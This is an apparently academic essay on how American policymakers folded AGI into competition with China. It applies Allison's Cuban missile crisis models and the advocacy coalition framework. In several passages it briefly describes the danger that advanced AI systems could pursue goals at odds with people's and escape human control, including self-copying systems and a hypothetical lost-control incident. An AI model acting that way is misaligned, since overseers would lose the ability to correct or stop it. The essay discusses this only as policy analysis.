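# Bureaucratic politics, advocacy coalitions and how Washington absorbed AGI into competition with China

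## AGI reaches Washington and becomes a China issue

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though researchers set different standards for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 percent, based on the cognitive tests psychologists give to people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set a higher standard, requiring an AGI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would be far more capable than any person, and it might follow AGI quickly if AI takes over the work of improving AI.

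American government documents now blur these terms. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, a news agency report from November 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". In a federal text after that date, SI can mean an ordinary chatbot.

AGI became a political subject in Washington in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2026, most officials and legislators who discussed advanced AI spoke of a race with China. This needs explaining because senators had also heard a different view first-hand.

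### A shared danger or a prize

The other view, the shared-risk framing, starts from the problem of control. Developers train current AI systems on huge amounts of data instead of writing out their rules, and they do not fully understand how the resulting systems work. If such a system became far more capable than people and pursued goals at odds with theirs, people might be unable to stop it. An out-of-control system would endanger both the United States and China, whichever country built it. The proposed remedy is restraint that several countries accept together.

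Those who frame AGI as a rivalry with China argue that once AI systems can do most AI research, a country with a small lead would improve its systems faster than anyone else, and its lead would grow. It could then develop new weapons, or defences that cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. Strategists call this position a decisive strategic advantage. On this view, the danger is that China reaches AGI first.

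*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls these the extinction doctrine and the dominance doctrine. Both predict fast progress and enormous power, but they disagree about whether the people who build a superintelligence could keep it under control. A third group of experts, whose view the paper labels the replacement doctrine, expects AI to automate a great deal of work without overturning the military balance or ending humanity. On this view, there is no point at which reaching AGI wins a race, yet several officials in the second Trump administration hold a view close to it and still speak of a race.

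### What senators heard in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of the hearing, includes his warning that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He suggested that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, pointed out that an American agency would have no power over AI from abroad, and asked how an international authority could regulate everyone fairly. Altman replied that the United States should go first but that "we do need something global". He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, as a precedent.

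Ten weeks later the subcommittee met again. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, spoke in his opening statement of "potentially even human extinction" and called for a new regulatory agency. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, warned of losing control of superhuman systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's second *Oversight of A.I.* volume (2024) records that he also wanted research on defences against rogue AI done in secure laboratories under multilateral oversight, to prevent an arms race. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked for a compulsory kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself.

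The shared-risk framing got a serious hearing in the Senate, but the senators treated this unfamiliar issue as one they knew, consumer protection. In May, Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had yet to name that fear. In July, Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. Both senators repeatedly returned to social media, which they believed Congress had failed to regulate in time.

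The same testimony also covered the rivalry with China. Altman called American leadership critical because, he said, powerful AI should reflect democratic values. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the July hearing that securing the supply chain for chips and models would give America "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without giving up its lead to adversaries. This argument treats the shared danger of AI as a reason to stay ahead, so people can accept it and still believe in the danger. That may be why the framing could shift from shared danger to competition with China with little dispute.

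### How the race took over

In November 2024, a commission set up by Congress to study economic and security relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. In July 2025, the Trump administration wrote in its AI Action Plan that it was "imperative" for the United States and its allies to "win this race". In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump described the difficulties that come with advanced AI as "new national security considerations". That September he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

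Members of Congress used the same language. In January 2026, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, spoke of an "overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race". Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained that month that the phrase had become commonplace and asked what strategies lay behind it. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports both remarks. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes bipartisan support for keeping the American lead at a congressional hearing in June.

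Politicians in Washington talked about AI as a competition with China before they took up AGI. In the autumn of 2016, more than six years before Altman's testimony, the Republican senator Ted Cruz warned of ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia.

Yet the legislators who used this language wanted different things. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, invoked an arms race with China while his committee worked on a bill to waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. Andy Barr of Kentucky wanted more coal. Meeks wanted to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China, and attacked the administration for allowing sales of less advanced ones. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use the narrative "to unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits. The number of speeches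 that mention a race is therefore weak evidence that legislators treat AGI as part of China policy, because some may use the word mainly to win support for energy projects.

The framing of AI as a shared risk also persisted. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. Conservatives criticised him for consorting with Chinese officials, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was any other nation setting the global standard. In November Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). VOA also quoted Trump, then at a summit in China, rejecting "any form of globalist regulation" but conceding that the technology has "some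 bad elements".

### The claim and four questions

The claim to test is that the existing China-competition coalition absorbed AGI before a new coalition could form. Absorption means that a coalition takes up a new issue, defines it in its own terms and handles it with its own policy tools. The China-competition coalition consists of the legislators of both parties, officials, think tanks and firms that treat technological rivalry with China as the central problem. Much of its thinking on AI goes back to a national commission that sat from 2018 to 2021.

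In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), Paul Triolo writes that around 2021 and 2022, a concern about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into a concern that China might misuse it or reach AGI first. Triolo opposes the export controls that followed, and this influences his account of their origins. One possible mechanism, from *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), is that existing competition with China makes audiences ready to accept "securitization", the treatment of an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. This is plausible, but such readiness is hard to observe, and one would also expect to see it if the threat were real.

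Four questions make the claim easier to check against a particular case.

1. Who handled the issue? A committee or office that already worked on China counts in favour of absorption, and a new body, or one with other business, counts against it.
2. How did they define the problem? They might fear losing a lead, or losing control of the technology itself.
3. Which instruments did they use? Export controls and defence spending were in the China-competition coalition's hands already. Licences for developers and international inspection were not.
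4. Did a separate shared-risk coalition survive? A few worried legislators do not make one. It needs common beliefs and coordinated action that lasts.

The Senate hearings of 2023 illustrate the first three questions. A Judiciary subcommittee handled the issue. Its members defined the problem as harm to voters, workers and consumers and, at the extreme, extinction, and they discussed licences, audits and an agency. By these three measures, the China-competition coalition had not absorbed AGI at these hearings, even though two company heads made its main argument there. Answering the fourth question requires evidence from a longer period than the two hearings cover.

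### Two simpler explanations

Perhaps China is a real threat and policy responded sensibly. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The models DeepSeek released in late 2024 and early 2025 showed that Chinese firms could build advanced systems despite American controls on chips.

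The evidence that China is racing to build AGI specifically is thinner. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) points out that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Beijing also has not moved to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state effort would need. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), adds that Chinese models have trailed American ones in evaluations throughout the past year, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up. Qian asked several of them how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

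That is a problem for the idea of a measured response, but it does not rule it out. If a lead in AI compounds, a gap of a few months might be too small to be safe, and a careful government would not rely much on a rival's published plans. The two accounts predict different things. A measured response should tighten when China gains ground, relax when China falls back, and give some weight to dangers that China and America share. If the issue has been absorbed into competition with China, its treatment should stay the same whatever the evaluations show.

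The other simple explanation is that firms used lobbying, campaign money and access to get Washington to adopt the framing that suited them. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Transformer reports that Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up; one official decided it was a sales pitch. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the government on the AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Google similarly said policy would decide the outcome of a "global AI competition". A political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority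 in AI.

Firms gained from the framing but wanted different things from it. Anthropic called for tighter controls on chips for China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls misguided. The Biden administration sided with Anthropic's view, but the Trump administration leaned towards Nvidia's. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI under Trump, said that winning meant a world running on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". Company influence may well explain this reversal, since each administration drew on a different circle of firms and investors. It is a weaker explanation for why both administrations called their policy a race with China, even though Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near.

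Transformer discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded two of the research organisations that the article credits with shaping Biden's approach. The article criticises that approach, so the connection does not obviously bias it in the funder's favour.

Both explanations leave out what happens inside government and among the groups around it. In Graham Allison's models of government decision-making, which he developed by studying the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, organisational routines and bargaining among officials can produce a policy that nobody chose as a whole. The advocacy coalition framework, a theory of how groups with shared beliefs compete over policy, suggests that an older coalition might get to a new issue first because it already has allies and convictions, while a new coalition still has to find them.

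## Allison's two models and the Cuban missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in western Cuba. President Kennedy gathered about fifteen advisers, who became known as the Executive Committee, or ExCom, and they argued in secret for most of a week. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of the island, and the Soviet Union eventually removed the missiles. Kennedy put the odds of disaster at between one in three and even.

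In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (1968) explained the decision to blockade Cuba with three different models. He did this to show how much an explanation depends on what the analyst assumes a government to be. The crisis was a hard test of his ideas about routine and bargaining, because if a government ever acts like one rational person, it should do so when a handful of men are deciding under the threat of nuclear war. AI policy mostly comes out of budgets, hearings and agency rules, where routine and bargaining can have more influence.

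### Model I: the state as one decision-maker

Most people explain foreign policy by asking what a country was trying to achieve. Allison calls this Model I, or the rational policy model. It treats the government as a single actor that has one set of goals, lists its options, estimates the consequences of each, and picks the one that serves its goals best. The analyst works backwards from the action to the goal. A shorter article under the same title (Allison 1969) gives the example of Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, who counted 200 large Soviet missiles and concluded that the Soviets wanted the ability to strike first.

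A Model I account explains the blockade by comparing the six options that ExCom considered. If Kennedy did nothing, nobody would believe his next warning, because he had publicly ruled out such missiles in Cuba. The Soviets could veto anything at the United Nations, and the missiles would become ready to fire while the diplomats talked. A secret offer to Fidel Castro was pointless, since Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion would mean fighting 20,000 of those troops. An air strike would kill Russians, might miss some missiles, and would look like Pearl Harbor. The remaining option, the blockade, was firm without being violent, gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down, and put any clash in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was strongest.

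This is a good explanation, and the argument that Washington's China policy is a measured response to a real threat has the same form. But the explanation of the missile crisis takes for granted when the missiles were discovered, what each option contained, and how the Navy would carry out the order. Allison's other two models are largely about those things.

### Model II: organisations and their routines

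In Model II, the organizational process model, a government is a loose alliance of large organisations. Leaders can disturb what these organisations do but have little control over it. No single office can handle all of foreign policy, so governments divide the work. In the United States, for example, the State Department conducts diplomacy and the CIA gathers intelligence. An office responsible for one part of a problem also decides much of how to handle it.

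Each office develops its own priorities over time. It hires certain people, promotes them for certain achievements and has its own allies in Congress. US Air Force officers earned promotion by flying, and the Air Force kept asking for new manned bombers. Kennedy's first budget raised the Air Force's funding by about 4 percent, but the Air Force protested because its share of defence spending had fallen.

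Large organisations also depend on routine. Hundreds of people can act together only if they have rehearsed. Allison calls a rehearsed action a program and the full set of them a repertoire. A leader who wants something done at short notice has to pick from the repertoire. When nothing in it fits, people look for an answer first near where the trouble appeared, and then among options similar to what they already do.

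The Soviet missile sites in Cuba show how following a routine can expose a government's secret. On 5 September 1962 a U-2 photographed anti-aircraft missile sites in western Cuba. Colonel Wright, an American intelligence officer, noticed that their trapezoidal layout resembled sites in the Soviet Union that protected long-range nuclear missiles. A government bent on secrecy would have changed the layout. Under Model II, the layout stayed the same because the crews built in Cuba what they had always built at home.

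The routines of American agencies determined when Washington discovered the missiles. On 12 September a CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a large missile on a highway. Such reports usually took nine to twelve days to reach Washington, and this one arrived on 21 September, two days after the heads of American intelligence had agreed that the Soviets would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. The committee that approved U-2 flights had also kept the planes away from western Cuba for fear of losing one. It reversed this policy on 4 October, but the flight that found the missiles took place ten days later, partly because the CIA and the Air Force argued about whose pilots should fly before settling on Air Force pilots in CIA planes.

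The Air Force then shaped the choice of response. Most of ExCom, including Kennedy, at first wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force, which already had contingency plans for getting rid of Castro, proposed a strike of about 500 sorties that also covered airports, storage depots and, as a favour to the Navy, the artillery facing the American base at Guantanamo. Its planners had classified the missiles as mobile, so they ruled out a smaller attack without studying it. In the second week of the crisis, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade, civilian experts found that moving the missiles took six days.

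The Navy had its own detailed plan for that. Its ships would signal each vessel to stop, fire a shot across the bow if it did not, and finally put a shot into the rudder. The British ambassador suggested intercepting Soviet ships nearer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think. Two of Kennedy's aides said the president agreed and made the Navy comply, but Allison doubted it. He worked out from the time and place of the first boarding that the destroyer must have been on the Navy's original line, 500 miles out, and concluded that the line had never moved.

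He called such reconstructions "somewhat speculative", and this one conflicts with Krasner's (1972) *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, which describes Kennedy's order as a move from 800 miles in to 500. On those figures, a destroyer 500 miles out was where the president wanted it.

Allison also retells a quarrel from Elie Abel's history of the crisis. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked the head of the Navy, Admiral George Anderson, what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. Anderson waved the manual of naval regulations at him and shouted, "It's all in there." The story shows an organisation relying on its procedures, but it does not show that the procedures changed the outcome.

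### Model III: bargaining among officials

Model II treats leaders as a group, while Model III, the governmental politics model, treats them as rivals as well as colleagues. Each leader's job gives him duties and bargaining advantages. Each also has stakes in the outcome: his view of the national interest, his department's interests, programs he has backed, and his own career. His power comes from his authority and expertise, his skill, and what the others believe about these strengths. The government's actions result from bargaining among the leaders and may be something none of them wanted.

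The bargaining follows regular paths, which Allison calls circuits in his 1968 paper and action channels in his later book. An action channel is the usual procedure for producing one kind of decision. It settles in advance who takes part, when they come in, what advantages they start with and which department carries out the result. In the Washington that Allison describes, decisions on buying weapons went through the annual budget, while a crisis went to the White House, the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the Treasury. An official outside the channel could have no way to act on his view, even if it was right.

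People in the same channel may disagree about what the issue is. In Allison's reconstruction, each of the men who had to respond to the missiles saw them as a different problem.

| Player | What he took the issue to be | What he wanted at first |
|---|---|---|
| President Kennedy | Khrushchev had broken a personal assurance and embarrassed him before an election | A limited air strike |
| Robert McNamara, defence secretary | The Soviets were bound to catch up in missiles, and this was not worth a nuclear war | To do nothing |
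| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | A case to put before the United Nations or the Organization of American States | Diplomacy, though he may have been playing devil's advocate |
| Robert Kennedy, attorney general and the president's brother | The president might go down in history as the author of an American Pearl Harbor | Any alternative to an air strike |
| The Joint Chiefs of Staff | A chance to get rid of Castro | Military action against Cuba |
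| John McCone, head of the CIA | A Soviet test of American nerve, as he had predicted | An air strike at once |

The blockade won because a coalition formed around it. Once McNamara saw that Kennedy insisted on a strong response, he backed the blockade as the mildest option that qualified. His opinion had weight because his department would carry out whatever the group decided. On the Wednesday, Kennedy flew to Connecticut to campaign so that the Soviets would not suspect anything. By the time he returned that evening, his brother Robert and his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, had joined McNamara. Kennedy trusted these three more than any of his other advisers, including those who still wanted an air strike. The Air Force's mistaken estimate also weakened the case for a strike.

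Allison thinks that if any one of these circumstances had been missing, Kennedy might have ordered the air strike. He also guesses, though no one can check this, that if the crisis had come eighteen months earlier, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen would not have been in the meetings and an air strike would probably have followed.

A promise Kennedy made to answer his critics also limited his options later. In September 1962, Republican candidates were attacking him for doing nothing about Soviet arms in Cuba. He replied that the arms were defensive and promised to act if offensive ones appeared. In October, that promise made it nearly impossible for him to ignore the missiles, a result few of his critics had intended.

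### What the models predict for a new issue

Under Model II, when a problem belongs to no one, leaders hand it to an existing organisation because that is what they have available. The problem goes to the office with the nearest routine, where staff look for an answer close to their current work and set up a small variation on a program they already run. Staff at an export-licensing office would ask which goods to keep from which country, while staff at a consumer regulator would ask whom the product could hurt.

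Allison gives an example from the Second World War of an existing program absorbing staff meant for a new task. In March 1940 General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, asked for a new branch within military intelligence to evaluate information about foreign threats. Military intelligence got more staff, but it assigned them to its existing work against spies and subversion. In December 1941, the month of Pearl Harbor, it was still doing little else.

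The weak point in the prediction is the word "nearest". AGI resembles a weapon, an export, a consumer product and a scientific hazard, and each resemblance points to a different office. Anyone who picks the nearest office after seeing which one got the issue will always be right, so a fair test requires naming the office beforehand, based on what each office was already doing. Model II also doesn't predict a focus on China in particular. The Senate Judiciary subcommittee that treated AGI as a matter of consumer protection in 2023 fits the model as well as a China committee would.

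Model III predicts instead that an issue with several faces will end up defined by whoever controls the action channel and gains from the definition. Each player in the channel will push the face that suits their job and their stakes, and those in control have the best chance of making theirs the official one. Which channel an issue enters first therefore matters a great deal, and officials have reason to fight over that before they fight over substance.

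Two features of the bureaucratic game make it harder to draw attention to an unfamiliar danger. Deadlines force busy people to decide before they have thought a question through, and in Allison's account a player who is unsure of his recommendation loses to players who are sure. People who worry about losing control of future AI systems usually speak of probabilities and have no tested remedy to offer, while an official who wants to stay ahead of China can propose something to do immediately.

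The other feature is vagueness. To get a decision through, a leader needs support from people who want different things, so he keeps both the decision and the reasons for it vague. Talk of an AI race is vague in this way, since members of Congress with quite different aims all use it. Under Model III, one would expect them to agree on the slogan but fight over what to do.

A government could also give a new issue its own office, so that existing routines and channels need not determine how it is handled. Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, studied agencies that governments set up to advance an idea. He found that agencies separate from the rest of the bureaucracy are more likely to survive but have less influence. If he is right, the existence of an office for AI risk shows little unless one also knows whether it kept its original purpose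 and whether other departments took notice of it.

### The president, and other objections

Krasner's main complaint is that these models understate the president's power. The president can appoint and dismiss department heads, move tasks between agencies, and decide whose advice he hears. Krasner calls the president's ear the most important action channel in the government. Robert Kennedy's post did not entitle him to a role in a missile crisis, and he took part because his brother wanted him there.

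Krasner also attacks the best-known line of bureaucratic politics, "where you stand depends on where you sit". McNamara ran the Pentagon but was among the most cautious men in ExCom, and Sorensen had no department to defend. In the arguments over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the defence secretary favoured diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military. Allison had allowed for this by saying that people bring "baggage", such as values and old commitments, to their jobs. But if baggage rather than their jobs explains what officials wanted, the model loses much of its power to predict.

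Krasner also differs from Allison in his account of the crisis. He thinks the most important decision was Kennedy's rejection of inaction and diplomacy at the very start, which another president might not have made. He blames the quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force for only five of the ten days between the order for the U-2 flight and the photographs, and attributes the rest to an engine failure and bad weather. He doubts that a more accurate Air Force estimate would have changed Kennedy's choice, because Kennedy had distrusted such estimates since the failed Bay of Pigs landing in 1961 and had other reasons to prefer a blockade.

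He does concede a good deal about how the government carried out the decision. The Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface while Kennedy and his advisers did not know it had made contact with Soviet vessels. So Kennedy could not control everything done in his name, even though he gave the crisis nearly all his time.

Krasner's objection to the theory is partly moral. If nobody can steer the government, voters have no reason to punish anyone for what it does, and politicians have an excuse for their failures. That may be a good reason to dislike the theory, but it is not evidence that the theory is false. His more useful argument is that departments make policy on their own when the president is not paying attention, and presidents pay attention to what they care about. Before crediting an office with the direction of AI policy, one should therefore check whether the president at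 the time had a view.

In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) criticized the models' logic and left the history aside. They found it hard to tell what the models assume and thought many of Allison's propositions followed only loosely from his premises. They argued that several of the main propositions in Model II are wrong on purely logical grounds.

To show the problem, they sorted models of policymaking by four features: whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether several share the same goals, how rational they are, and how much they know. Model I is easy to place because it has one decision-maker who is perfectly rational and fully informed. Models II and III are harder. Model II seems to be about people with limited powers of reasoning who follow simple rules, but Allison also writes of organisations with conflicting aims. Model III seems to be about shrewd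 bargainers, but he also describes them misunderstanding each other and missing decisions. Both models can describe several decision-makers with conflicting goals, limited rationality and incomplete information, so a case that fits one may well fit the other.

Bendor and Hammond also argue that people who want the same thing can fail to coordinate when each has different information, so a muddled policy does not prove that officials were fighting. They add that Allison made Model I too easy to reject by assuming that the state knows everything it needs to know. A stronger version than the one he tested would allow for a perfectly rational government that is unsure what its rival can do or intends. Such a government could treat AGI as a race simply because it cannot rule one out, even if no office or channel had distorted the issue.

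Allison had had time to answer these critics by 1999, when he and Philip Zelikow published a second edition of *Essence of Decision*, the book that had grown from the early papers. They kept the three models but renamed Model II from organizational process to organizational behavior. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein (2000) judged that the new edition did not explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

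If Bernstein is right, the missile crisis cannot be used as proof of the models. Allison had claimed less than that in a footnote to his 1969 article, where he described his three accounts as exercises in generating hypotheses more than in testing them. Researchers can still use the models to generate hypotheses about AGI, as long as they test them on new cases.

### What would count against each model

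Model I is the hardest to disprove. When one of its predictions fails, its users can call the policy a mistake, as Allison notes, or say the government had a different goal. Testing the model requires specifying the goal in advance, which the idea of a measured response to China does. If policy then failed to follow China's progress, the model's users could blame poor information for a while, but not once good evidence had reached the people in charge.

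Model II would be hard to reconcile with a government doing something this year for which no office had a routine last year. Krasner's examples were President Nixon's visit to China and his new economic policy. Because Allison's model allows for sudden change after a major crisis, when everyone can see that the old procedures have failed, a sharp change without such a failure is a better test. In AI policy, that could be an agency with new staff and new tools that kept to the job it was set up for, or an export-control office that began to work on a danger its controls could not address.

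It would count against Model III if officials' posts did not help to predict their positions, or if people outside the channel prevailed over those who controlled it. It would also count against the model if every channel produced the same definition of AGI, whoever ran it. That would suggest that officials had agreed before they started to bargain, and an analyst would have to look for the source of that agreement.

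Because Models II and III overlap so much, it helps to look at moments when their predictions should differ, such as a change of administration. This replaces most of the senior players within weeks but leaves most of the offices and their procedures in place. If the handling of AI continues much as before, that favours routine as the explanation. If it reverses while the offices stay the same, that favours either bargaining among the new players or Krasner's view that presidents get what they want. Distinguishing between those two requires knowing what the president wanted before the bargaining began.

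Both models also deal mainly with the executive branch. Allison included influential members of Congress, journalists and interest groups, but only as occasional players or as a group surrounding the central game. Much of the argument over AGI took place in that outer group, among think tanks, companies and legislators who worked together for years across several institutions. Bargaining inside the government does not explain what kept them working together.

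## The advocacy coalition framework and how it treats new issues

According to the advocacy coalition framework (ACF), people in different institutions work together for years because they share beliefs about a policy and want to turn those beliefs into law before their opponents enact theirs. The American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published the framework in 1988 after studying energy and environmental policy. They designed it for disputes over both goals and technical facts.

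The framework divides politics into policy subsystems. A subsystem consists of the people who regularly try to influence policy on one topic in one territory, such as water policy in California. In *Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier (2007) includes legislators, officials, lobbyists, specialist researchers and journalists, and some judges.

Sabatier and his co-author Christopher Weible identify the boundaries of a subsystem by looking at the institutions that bring people together. Sabatier and a colleague once decided that pollution from cars had its own subsystem in the United States, rather than belonging to air pollution in general, because it had a separate title in the Clean Air Act, large units in the federal and Californian agencies, and its own lobbyists and researchers. When Altman testified in May 2023, AGI had no statute or federal agency of its own.

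### Three levels of belief

The framework sorts beliefs by how general they are. Deep core beliefs are convictions about human nature, liberty and equality, how far government should interfere with markets, and whose welfare matters most. People acquire them mostly in childhood and rarely change them. Policy core beliefs apply these convictions to a whole subsystem and cover how serious the problem is, what causes it and who should act. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as a program's budget or the causes of a problem in one town. They change more easily because changing them requires less evidence and agreement from fewer people.

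In AI policy, the view that American welfare comes before that of other countries is a deep core belief. The view that the main danger of AGI is China getting it first is a policy core belief. An opinion about how powerful a chip must be before it needs an export licence is a secondary belief.

People do not always derive one level of belief from another. Conservatives usually prefer markets, but some support strict rules on water pollution because they think the market fails there. People with opposed policy core beliefs can also agree on a detail. Around Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, one side wanted to develop land and the other wanted to preserve it, yet both might accept limits on building on steep slopes where erosion was severe.

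Chip controls may be a detail of this kind, because people who fear losing control of AI can support them for their own reasons, as Amodei did before the Senate. A person's support for the controls is therefore not enough to identify their coalition.

### What makes a coalition

An advocacy coalition is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions. Coordination can be strong, as when allies draw up a plan and carry it out together, or weak, as when they watch one another and adjust. Weible and Nohrstedt, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, report that subsystems usually contain one to five coalitions. Sometimes one dominates for a long time because its opponents are inactive or disorganised.

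Joining a coalition takes effort, and people could leave the work to others, but Sabatier and Weible give three reasons why they join anyway. Allies trust each other, which makes it easier to cooperate. Weak coordination takes little effort. People also exaggerate what they would lose if the other side won.

The framework uses the term "devil shift" for people's tendency to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. This happens because people interpret new information through what they already believe, so opponents draw different conclusions from the same report and each suspects the other of bad faith. People also remember defeats better than victories, which makes the other side look stronger. As a result, they stay close to their allies and avoid their opponents, which leaves them few chances to correct the impression.

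The political scientist Edella Schlager objected in 1995 that shared beliefs do not prove that people coordinate. Weible later asked people involved in marine conservation in California whom they tried to coordinate with, and they mostly named organisations with similar policy core beliefs. But by 2007 no study had tested the three reasons for joining a coalition. Material interest may also matter more than the framework suggests, at least for for-profit organisations.

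Schlager's objection applies to the China-competition coalition too, since members of Congress who all talk about a race may not be working together.

Coalitions compete with six kinds of resources: members with legal authority to make policy decisions, public support, information, activists, money and skilful leaders. A dominant coalition has more members in positions of authority than its rivals do. Bengio and Russell gave the Senate information in 2023, but neither had the authority to make policy decisions.

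The framework uses the term "policy brokers" for people who mainly want to keep the conflict between coalitions within bounds and find a reasonable solution, rather than win. They can come from any organisation. New evidence that does not persuade the opposing coalition can still change policy by persuading the brokers.

### Four paths to policy change

In the framework's original version, major change in a subsystem required an external shock, such as a recession, an election or a decision in another policy area. For example, the Iranian revolution of 1979 affected American rules on car pollution through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan. A shock can shift money and attention from one coalition to another, or open a new venue (an institution with authority to decide). A shock does not guarantee change, because someone has to make use of it.

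Sabatier and Weible later added internal events, which are disasters within the subsystem itself, such as the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in oil policy. An internal event suggests that the dominant coalition's policies have failed, so its members begin to doubt their beliefs, while the minority feels vindicated. An external shock bears less obviously on the dominant coalition's beliefs.

Whether an event is internal depends on where the subsystem ends. Suppose an American company lost control of an AI system. If AGI had its own subsystem, the accident would be internal and would count against whoever had been running AI policy. If AGI had become part of China policy, the accident would be external, and members of the China-competition coalition could say it had no bearing on their view of China. Absorbing AGI into China policy might therefore protect their beliefs from the kind of accident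 that supporters of the shared-risk framing would expect to change minds. The AI incidents of 2026 make it possible to check this.

Learning, the third path, is a lasting change of mind that comes from experience or new information. It can take ten years or more and mostly affects secondary beliefs. According to Weible and Nohrstedt, opponents are most likely to learn from each other when the conflict is moderate, when experts from both sides meet in a respected professional forum, and when there are accepted data and theory. They also expect more learning about natural systems than about political ones, because people in political systems act strategically. AGI is a poor candidate for such learning, since there is no accepted measure of the risk of losing control and much of the argument is about what the Chinese government intends. The evidence for these conditions is mixed, however, and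 one study found that opponents also learned from each other about policy core beliefs.

The last path is a negotiated agreement, like the one that coalitions around Lake Tahoe reached in the 1980s after decades of fighting. It requires a "hurting stalemate", in which every side finds the present situation unacceptable. All the important groups have to take part, including the difficult ones, and they need at least a year or so to build trust. They are more likely to agree if they have few other venues where they could get their way. A coalition that is content with present policy has little reason to negotiate, so this path is closed to the shared-risk side while its opponents are getting most of what they want.

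### When an issue is new

Most of these expectations are based on subsystems that have existed for decades. A nascent subsystem forms around a new issue, when people are still working out what they want and know little about what others want. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) gives three signs of one: the issue or its framing is new, no policy deals with it yet, and nobody is sure which authority should handle it. AGI showed all three signs in Washington in 2023.

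A new issue may develop its own subsystem, in which people form loose and temporary alliances. Or an existing subsystem may absorb it, and the coalitions on the new issue should then mirror the old ones. One test of whether the China subsystem absorbed AGI is therefore whether people took the same sides on AGI as they already had on China.

In *Drivers for Policy Agreement in Nascent Subsystems*, Ingold, Fischer and Cairney (2017) studied how organisations find others they agree with at this early stage. They looked at fracking, which extracts gas by cracking rock underground. It had caused a gas boom in the United States and was becoming a political issue in Europe. They compared the United Kingdom, where the government leaned towards allowing fracking, with two Swiss cantons that did not. Neuchâtel imposed a ten-year moratorium in 2014 after a company planned to drill there. Bern was moving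 towards a ban even though nobody had a project there.

In 2014 they surveyed government bodies, parties, companies, environmental groups and research institutes, with response rates between 48 and 65 percent. The analysis covered 34 organisations in the UK, 30 in Neuchâtel and 23 in Bern. Each respondent received a list of the others and marked those it agreed with about how to regulate fracking. On average, agreement appeared in only 13 to 19 percent of the possible links.

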